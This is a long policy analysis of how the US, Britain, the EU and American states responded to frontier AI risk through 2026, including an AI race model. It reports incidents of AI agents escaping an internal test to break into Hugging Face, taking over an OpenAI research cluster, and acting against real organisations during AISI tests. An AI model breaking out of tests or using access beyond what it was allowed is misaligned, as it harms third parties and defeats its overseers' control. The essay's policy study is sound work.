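| 12 February | 216 | The force's 120 days end | Officials |

Eighty days is quick for a government. After a comet hit Jupiter, Congress took four years to give NASA a target for finding asteroids. But nearly five months after the attack, the federal response had placed no new legal duty on AI developers. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a body that coordinates prosecutions of people who misuse AI and advises on proposals to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

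Older laws still apply. The FTC can demand documents, and anyone harmed by a product can sue its maker. The June order also directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That directive fits deliberate criminal use better than a case in which a company's AI agents broke into someone's systems without being asked to.

### Whose advice Trump took

The best-documented decision is Trump's delay of the AI executive order in May. Bessent's side of the administration reportedly took the risk from frontier models seriously and wanted the order signed. OpenAI reportedly supported it too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg opposed at least parts of it. One official told reporters that Sacks had made his call "unbeknownst to anybody". Trump therefore had advice in favour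 of acting, but for twelve days he preferred advice against it from people who mostly held no government post.

Trump's supporters were also divided. Days before the ceremony, his former chief strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from his political movement asked him to require testing of advanced models. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, contrasts the billionaires with Trump's movement, much of which favours regulation.

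Among officials the disagreement has been fairly narrow. Intelligence agencies sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The Super Intelligence Force's charter reportedly asks whether companies should have a legal duty to report break-ins and attempts to get round their safeguards. None of the officials leading the force publicly urged Trump to slow AI development. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", a remark quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

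The advice to slow down came from outside the government. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. He warned in the autumn that Congress had "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median AI researcher in surveys by AI Impacts gives about a 10 per cent chance that the technology kills everyone. The 2023 survey's medians were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read.

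Trump almost certainly knew of these warnings. He publicly rejected the policies that many of the people giving them wanted, and Amodei signed the accord alongside him two and a half weeks after publishing his essay. Much less is known about what scientists told Trump in private. The only formal request for scientific advice after the attack came from the force in mid-October, after the accord was signed. Truman, by contrast, had a written report from his scientific advisers three months before he decided on the hydrogen bomb. Like Truman and Boris Johnson, Trump mostly chose among advisers, but he had less of a procedure for hearing them, and the people who reached him late by telephone seem to have had an advantage.

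### The administration's case and its critics

The administration argues that delay would do real harm, whereas a catastrophe is speculative. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, said that slowing American companies would not stop rival countries. "There is no magical kill switch somewhere," he told CNBC in an interview that MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarised. Sacks has gone further and accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suit it, a strategy known as regulatory capture. The suspicion is reasonable in principle, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. It fits the events of 2026 less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work.

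A second argument for self-regulation is that it can change as fast as the technology. Companies know their models best, and officials writing detailed rules in 2023 would not have had swarms of agents in mind. Vice President Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and cites how financial regulators manage risk (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Banks, however, must follow binding rules, and their examiners can punish them.

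Kupor also said that companies would not be left to assess themselves. Auditors could report to company boards, he said, while officials kept the power to check and to enforce the law, and a company that releases a product it cannot control should remember that it can be sued. Liability gives companies a good reason to avoid ordinary accidents but much less reason to avoid a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed what a company is able to pay, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue.

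Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted the May order signed, conceded that inspection has drawbacks. A company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. CAISI might not have enough staff to keep up, because developers had recently released six models within three months. Officials could also favour some businesses over others when choosing which partners get early access. Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks. They objected that the administration had made voluntary measures the most it would accept, when they should have been a minimum. They argued that if a serious attack came, the White House would have no orderly procedure and would improvise under pressure, which tends to produce worse rules than careful drafting.

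This was written in May, and events in July partly tested it. The accord came quickly, but it was not an overreaction. If anything, the government did too little, perhaps because the attack hurt few ordinary people.

Democrats in Congress doubted that the force would change much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was mainly public relations. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* relays a report that several influential Republican senators had not been told about it beforehand. Without a law, a later president could drop the arrangement as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order, and a company could drop its promises even sooner.

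Another weakness is that the accord sends the auditors' reports to the company's own board, when verification requires somebody outside the company to see the results. Board members have a duty to shareholders, who could lose a lot of money if an audit delayed a model. Still, an independent committee is better than none, and a bad report would be awkward to ignore.

In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, and said the industry probably needed to change course. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. The accord similarly calls for companies to watch for danger without specifying what they must do if they find it, beyond fixing the problem.

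### What Congress could pass over a veto

According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers tackling large global problems, the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in the congressional elections on 3 November. He guesses that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Trump's party.

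The opinion polls Wiblin cites are less ambiguous. Four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if development slows, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans. About 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent too slowly. But polls like this measure what people prefer when asked, which is little evidence of whether they would vote against a politician who did nothing. Wiblin himself says AI was not one of the top three issues.

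Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. If all 56 Democrats supported an AI bill, it would need four Republicans to get through. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favor, that would require eleven Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Several Republicans, including Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and John Kennedy, have pressed for action on AI, but Wiblin doubts there are yet enough votes for rules strong enough to matter.

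He expects narrower measures to do better. Some might win 70 or more votes in the Senate, such as requiring companies to protect their models' weights from foreign spies before training anything more powerful. He thinks majorities in both parties would probably support tighter controls on chip exports, and might support protections for employees who report dangers, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and ways to shut a model down. Several of these would be binding rules with penalties, and the duty to report incidents would restore a little of what Biden's order required.

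Congress could also attach AI measures to a bill that the president badly needs, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests attaching proper funding for CAISI. Such bills are hard, but not impossible, to veto. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days, its only override of his first term. The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it dislikes, and either chamber can question company staff under oath. Wiblin would ask OpenAI for a full account of how its agents took over one of its research clusters, and ask every developer whether it has run safety tests too embarrassing to publish.

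None of this would slow AI development, and he considers slowing it the minimum. He wants companies to have time to test models of roughly human ability before they build anything much more capable, and he thinks AI could be doing all of its own research and development as early as 2027. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes further. It would prohibit systems far more capable than people, pause advanced development until safety rules exist, and create a new department to oversee AI. While Congress is this divided, it is unlikely to override a veto of the bill.

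Wiblin therefore puts much of his hope in the next warning shot. He says the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did the most to build support in Congress, and he guesses that changing Trump's mind, or overriding him, will take something at least as shocking. It could be another break-in that interrupts services people use every day or, at worst, an AI-caused pandemic. Politicians might then be 10 or 100 times more willing to act, but only for a few weeks, so he thinks people who want good laws should write them now, while they have time to think.

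He expects the politics to be quite different in those weeks. Until now, the people writing AI rules have tried to interfere with companies as little as possible, whereas an angry public might want interference for its own sake. Most of the legislators involved would be new to the subject. Politicians would also need a message they could explain to voters, and his guess is "ban superintelligence".

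The asteroid case offers some support for this plan. Astronomers had published a detailed search programme two years before the comet struck Jupiter, so Congress did not have to start from nothing. But Britain's detailed pandemic plans in 2020 were for influenza, and the pandemic was caused by a coronavirus. A bill written for rogue agents might likewise be little use after a laboratory accident, so the drafters would need several bills, or one that gives an agency broad powers. The next incident might also not be frightening enough to move Congress, or might be too large to recover from. Wiblin accepts that some people should work on policy today as well.

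### Answering the six questions in December 2026

Part of the danger is visible, because models have broken into real companies and developers have said so publicly. But outsiders know about most of these incidents only because the developer or the victim disclosed them, and no federal AI safety law requires developers to report them. Nobody has seen an AI cause deaths on a large scale, so officials can still call that danger speculative if they want to.

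Belief in the danger has varied with the president. Biden's officials were worried enough to demand information. Trump's officials worry about hacking, biological weapons and Chinese competition, and have acted on hacking when a model alarmed them. Trump himself rejects the idea that AI might destroy humanity, and he can veto bills.

Self-interest has not pushed him towards caution, because he and Clayton see AI much as Truman's advisers saw the hydrogen bomb, as something dangerous for a rival to have first. In the terms of James Miller's race, they think haste greatly improves the chance of winning and adds very little to the chance that everybody dies. If Hubinger's figure is anywhere near right, they are badly mistaken about their own interest. Politicians also want to win elections, and in November that began to favour regulation.

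Trump gave rivalry with China as his reason for postponing even a voluntary order, and Kupor gave the same reason for not slowing down. American companies also compete with each other, so a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A federal rule could solve that problem without any foreign agreement, which is presumably why some of the companies have asked for such a rule.

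The response is not yet sufficient. As of 3 December 2026, the United States has less binding federal control over the training of frontier models than it had in December 2023, although the models have become far more capable. It does have an accord, a testing centre and a task force that might recommend a duty to report incidents, and Congress might impose one. This slow start could prove adequate if development takes decades, but it would be far too slow if Wiblin is right about 2027.

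Some of this would probably have happened without campaigning. Officials responsible for banks and computer networks had their own reasons to fear a model that finds security flaws, and they didn't need outside pressure to write an order about it. Worry about losing control of AI reached politics through people outside government. Researchers had argued about it for two decades, METR investigated the July attack, and Coxon gave up his job to warn people. Without them, the Hugging Face break-in might have been treated as an unusually large hacking incident. Other people outside government worked hard in the other direction, as they had over the hydrogen bomb, and in May three of them reached the president in time to stop a signing ceremony.

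## Britain, the European Union and American states: who has passed binding rules on AI

The White House Accord relies on promises from AI companies. Britain hired scientists to test frontier models but has passed no law governing those models. The European Union has a law and, since August 2026, the power to enforce it. California and New York have passed laws, but Congress has not, and the Trump administration has tried to override the states. The public record of who wrote these rules and who fought them is fairly good, which helps in judging whether governments make such rules without dedicated effort from others.

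### Britain hires testers

In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the Financial Times that companies were racing to build "God-like AI" and needed to slow down. Two months later the British government put him in charge of a new taskforce on frontier AI, with £100 million of initial funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

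The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 technical researchers in the spring of 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and more than 100 by October 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). The American testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV. That implies AISI's annual budget is around $80 million. The autumn 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million, an increase the industry's trade body had asked for, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*.

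AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. It had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8-fold in a year, compared with about 5.3-fold for every five months.

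In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), an expert government body, made much the same kind of mistake as the companies it tests. In one of its own tests, agents were doing a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed a week later that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

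On 29 November AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques had serious limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also said it was highly uncertain whether AI would outrun human control.

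AISI can test unreleased models only if their developers agree and the American government doesn't object. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration temporarily blocked testers outside the United States from using the newest models in 2026. British officials negotiated with the companies and the American government for weeks before AISI regained access, including to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could not easily have forced an American company to disobey its own government, but it could have made testing a condition of selling the model in Britain.

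### The bill that Britain has not introduced

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It won, but by the end of November 2026 its government had not introduced a bill to do this. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies British politicians, notes that the government also promised to give AISI a basis in law.

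In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In his October statement, he said ministers were considering amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to deal with loss of control and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She thought even a duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, such as hospitals and power companies.

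Later that month the government proposed a clause that might go much further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the Lords, has separately proposed giving AISI legal powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The cyber bill might therefore become a partial AI law, though its main purpose is to make essential services defend themselves.

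On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, found ten gaps in Britain's protections, including a lack of powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt an unsafe release. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), notes that AISI is not a regulator, and that nobody can make a company act if it disagrees with AISI about a model's safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee also wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause dangerous training and block releases.

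Twelve days later, Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the government will pass the cyber bill, which requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But it announces no bill on frontier AI.

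AI seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office in July, according to a Financial Times article summarised in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* A commentator it quotes thinks he became really concerned only after AISI's letter and a cyber-attack that took some of the welfare ministry's services offline in November. AISI's work helped convince the prime minister, a good return on $80 million a year, but three years of testing had not produced a law.

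### The European Union's law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its officials modelled it on product safety law and sorted AI systems by what people would use them for, such as marking exams or choosing job applicants. The proposal barely considered general-purpose models, which can be put to many uses. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, was among those who urged lawmakers to include them. TIME later reported that OpenAI lobbied officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves.

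After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the European Parliament added duties for the models behind such products. A year later France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with self-regulation. The French developer Mistral had argued against the duties, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company. Negotiators kept the duties but reserved the heaviest for models with "systemic risk" (roughly, those capable enough to cause harm across the EU). The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

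Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists what the developers of these models must do:

- evaluate the model, including by trying deliberately to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
- assess the systemic risks and reduce them;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from cyber-attack.

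Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties. They began in August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. A code of practice written by independent experts gives companies one way to show that they are obeying the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

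Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, that is about eleven days of sales. A company might risk that to launch a model a month before a rival, so the power to take a model off the European market is probably the bigger threat.

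The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for misleading answers, and can itself evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient. By early December it had announced no fine or restriction on a frontier model under these powers.

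The EU may not have enough people to do much more. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain, with a much smaller economy, has about three times as many specialists but none of the EU's powers. The EU can also draw on a panel of 60 outside scientists. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the Act covers a model's whole life and gives her the tools to deal with AI that escapes control. However, the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear that it would cover a model that a company builds and uses only on its own premises in California. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test.

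### What Europe postponed

The EU has delayed much of the rest of the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the duties for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. A year later the EU passed an amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, that partly granted their request. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the law moved the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

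The duties for frontier models stayed in place, so the delay mattered less to the risk of an AI catastrophe than many headlines suggested. But the delayed rules for high-risk uses cover AI that helps to run power grids or water supplies, where a rogue or hijacked system could do great damage.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover. A company can therefore be fined more for a nude-image app than for hiding a serious accident with a frontier model.

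Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on influencing the EU. The estimate covers all the industry's interests, from privacy to competition law, and nobody has published a reliable figure for the AI Act alone.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Campaign groups sponsored the bill, which in California usually means they helped to draft and promote it. They included Encode, which young activists founded, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction.

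SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyber-attack.

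OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it would impose strict rules on large models even for harmless uses, while overlooking small models that might be just as dangerous. His concern about small models was reasonable, but a bill that covered them would have met even more opposition.

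Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, that drew on their report. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of danger. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on unreasonably risky releases.

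New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. Assembly member Alex Bores, a former software engineer, wrote it with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after the sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

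| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Any developer of such a model | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
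| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Start | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Fines under the American state laws are tiny for large AI developers. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe the EU $600 million, but could owe California only $1 million for each violation. The state laws may have more effect through the public record they create than through fines, because regulators, customers and people suing a company can cite its published safety plan if the company breaks it.

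The fight over these laws has since moved into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. It chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

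### The attempt to override the states

A federal statute can override state law, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Senate removed the measure from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the order does not cancel any state law and that a president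 has no power to do so alone.

Pressure can weaken a state law even without a court ruling. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any judge had ruled. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since Colorado's governor had been asking for changes since the day he signed the original.

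In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. According to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), it would also have written existing federal programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about advanced AI. In July the sponsors introduced a version of the bill as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws.

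Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has proposed a frontier AI law there, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow nearly 150-fold in three years.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, wants one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, says that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. The complaint is reasonable for AI laws in general, since states enacted 131 of them in 2025 by CCIA's count, but it applies much less to frontier laws that put their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. CCIA also claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by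 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

Opponents of pre-emption have been winning lately. In September 2026 a group of organisations wrote to the Senate asking for binding federal standards that would let states go further. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the letter (ARI, 2026). On 22 November governors of both parties asked Congress to let states keep their authority over consumers, workers and children, while the federal government handles national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

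Trahan has now proposed a federal "floor", which would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version, which Trump could still veto, would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI.

### Why some governments passed rules

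All these governments could see the danger, and Britain's could see it best because AISI's researchers could watch models improve without relying on what companies chose to publish. Europe and the two American states wrote their main rules before any AI had broken out of a test and attacked a real company. They regulated a danger that was still mostly a prediction, as Congress did when it let the EPA restrict CFCs in 1977.

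It is harder to tell how firmly they believed a catastrophe could happen. Burnham now speaks as though he believes it. The European Commission mostly wanted safe products and protection for people's rights when it drafted the AI Act, and legislators can vote for incident reports without expecting anyone to lose control of AI. Belief in the worst outcome may therefore matter less for modest rules than the argument for hope implies, though it would matter more for rules that stop a company from building something profitable.

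Politicians have mixed interests. British MPs want public trust and safety, but their committee also hopes that AI could add up to £400 billion to the economy within ten years. California taxes the companies it regulates. Voters seem to be pushing politicians towards regulation. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of American voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote in November 2026. The question combined the two, so some may have been thinking mainly about data centres' effect on electricity bills.

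In these jurisdictions, rivalry was more about investment than war. Britain took Washington's position into account when it delayed its bill, and European companies argued that strict rules would leave them further behind American companies. But the fear of losing business did not block all regulation. The EU kept its duties for frontier models, and California regulated companies that could threaten to move.

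None of these responses is sufficient yet. The EU's is the strongest because the Commission can keep a dangerous model off a very large market, but a company could still train that model elsewhere. The state laws mostly require developers to write a plan, follow it and report accidents. Britain's AISI has staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous, but they can't stop its release, and no government has combined that expertise with the Commission's powers.

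The EU offers the best evidence that governments can make AI rules unprompted. Officials proposed the AI Act as part of their ordinary work, and they would probably have produced some AI law even if nobody had campaigned about extinction. Outsiders and the arrival of ChatGPT had more influence on the rules for the most powerful models. In California, campaigners who feared a catastrophe helped to write SB 1047. Its failure led to SB 53, which New York then largely copied. Without those campaigners, states would still have passed many AI laws, but probably about deepfakes, hiring and children, with little about models escaping control.

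Campaigners had more success in getting rules considered than in getting the versions they wanted. Newsom and Hochul both removed the bans on unreasonably risky releases, after companies had lobbied against such rules. Companies have also asked for regulation. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a federal law that would let the government block unsafe models and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a law would be stricter than any AI rule now in force in California or New York.

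## The United States and China: whether rivals will slow down together

The usual objection to a law like the one Amodei proposed is that Chinese developers would continue at full speed. Trump and Kupor both used this objection to argue against slowing American companies, and the situation it describes resembles the race between two militaries that James Miller described in 2013. One possible answer is that hurrying might be a mistake even for a state whose rival hurries. Another is that the two states might agree to slow down and check on each other.

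### A model of the race

Carl Shulman helped to write the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

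score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's caution affects the outcome, so a careful team that loses protects nobody.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

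Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by *Δ*. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the other team to overtake it:

1. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the rival must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*.
2. The rival's AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *Δ*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it.
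3. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*).
4. The rival therefore holds back as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*.

So the leader chooses a safety level *s* equal to its lead divided by the enmity, *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader raises its safety level to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. If its lead also doubles to 0.4, its safety level reaches 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

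The model's most surprising result is about information. These are the average chances of disaster that its formulas give for two teams:

| *µ* | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |

The higher *µ* is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on cutting corners. It is always safest for the teams to know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that knows it is weak, or that the race is close, has more reason to cut corners. But the second row shows that it can be safer for both teams to know each other's capability as well as their own than for each to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more information in such cases and keep secrets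 in others, though they admit that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row rise to 80 per cent when nobody knows anything and 83 per cent when everybody knows everything. In reality there are more than two teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

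The model leaves out much of what matters between governments. Its teams choose once, and they can't make agreements, inspect each other or punish cheating. They all feel the same enmity, and none would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, while Trump and Amodei disagree about how much it adds. The formula is still a useful guide to what helps. It helps if the leader has a larger lead and is willing to give up some of it to be cautious, or if each side is less afraid of what happens if the other wins.

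### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. If both assumptions are true, a race increases three dangers. A rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to start a war before the leader finishes. Haste makes it more likely that nobody can control the superintelligence. And if the leader keeps control, the power it gains could undermine liberal democracy.

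Katzke and Futerman therefore think that states face a trust dilemma instead of the prisoner's dilemma that Miller described. In a trust dilemma, each state most wants both to go slowly, and hurries only because it fears the other will.

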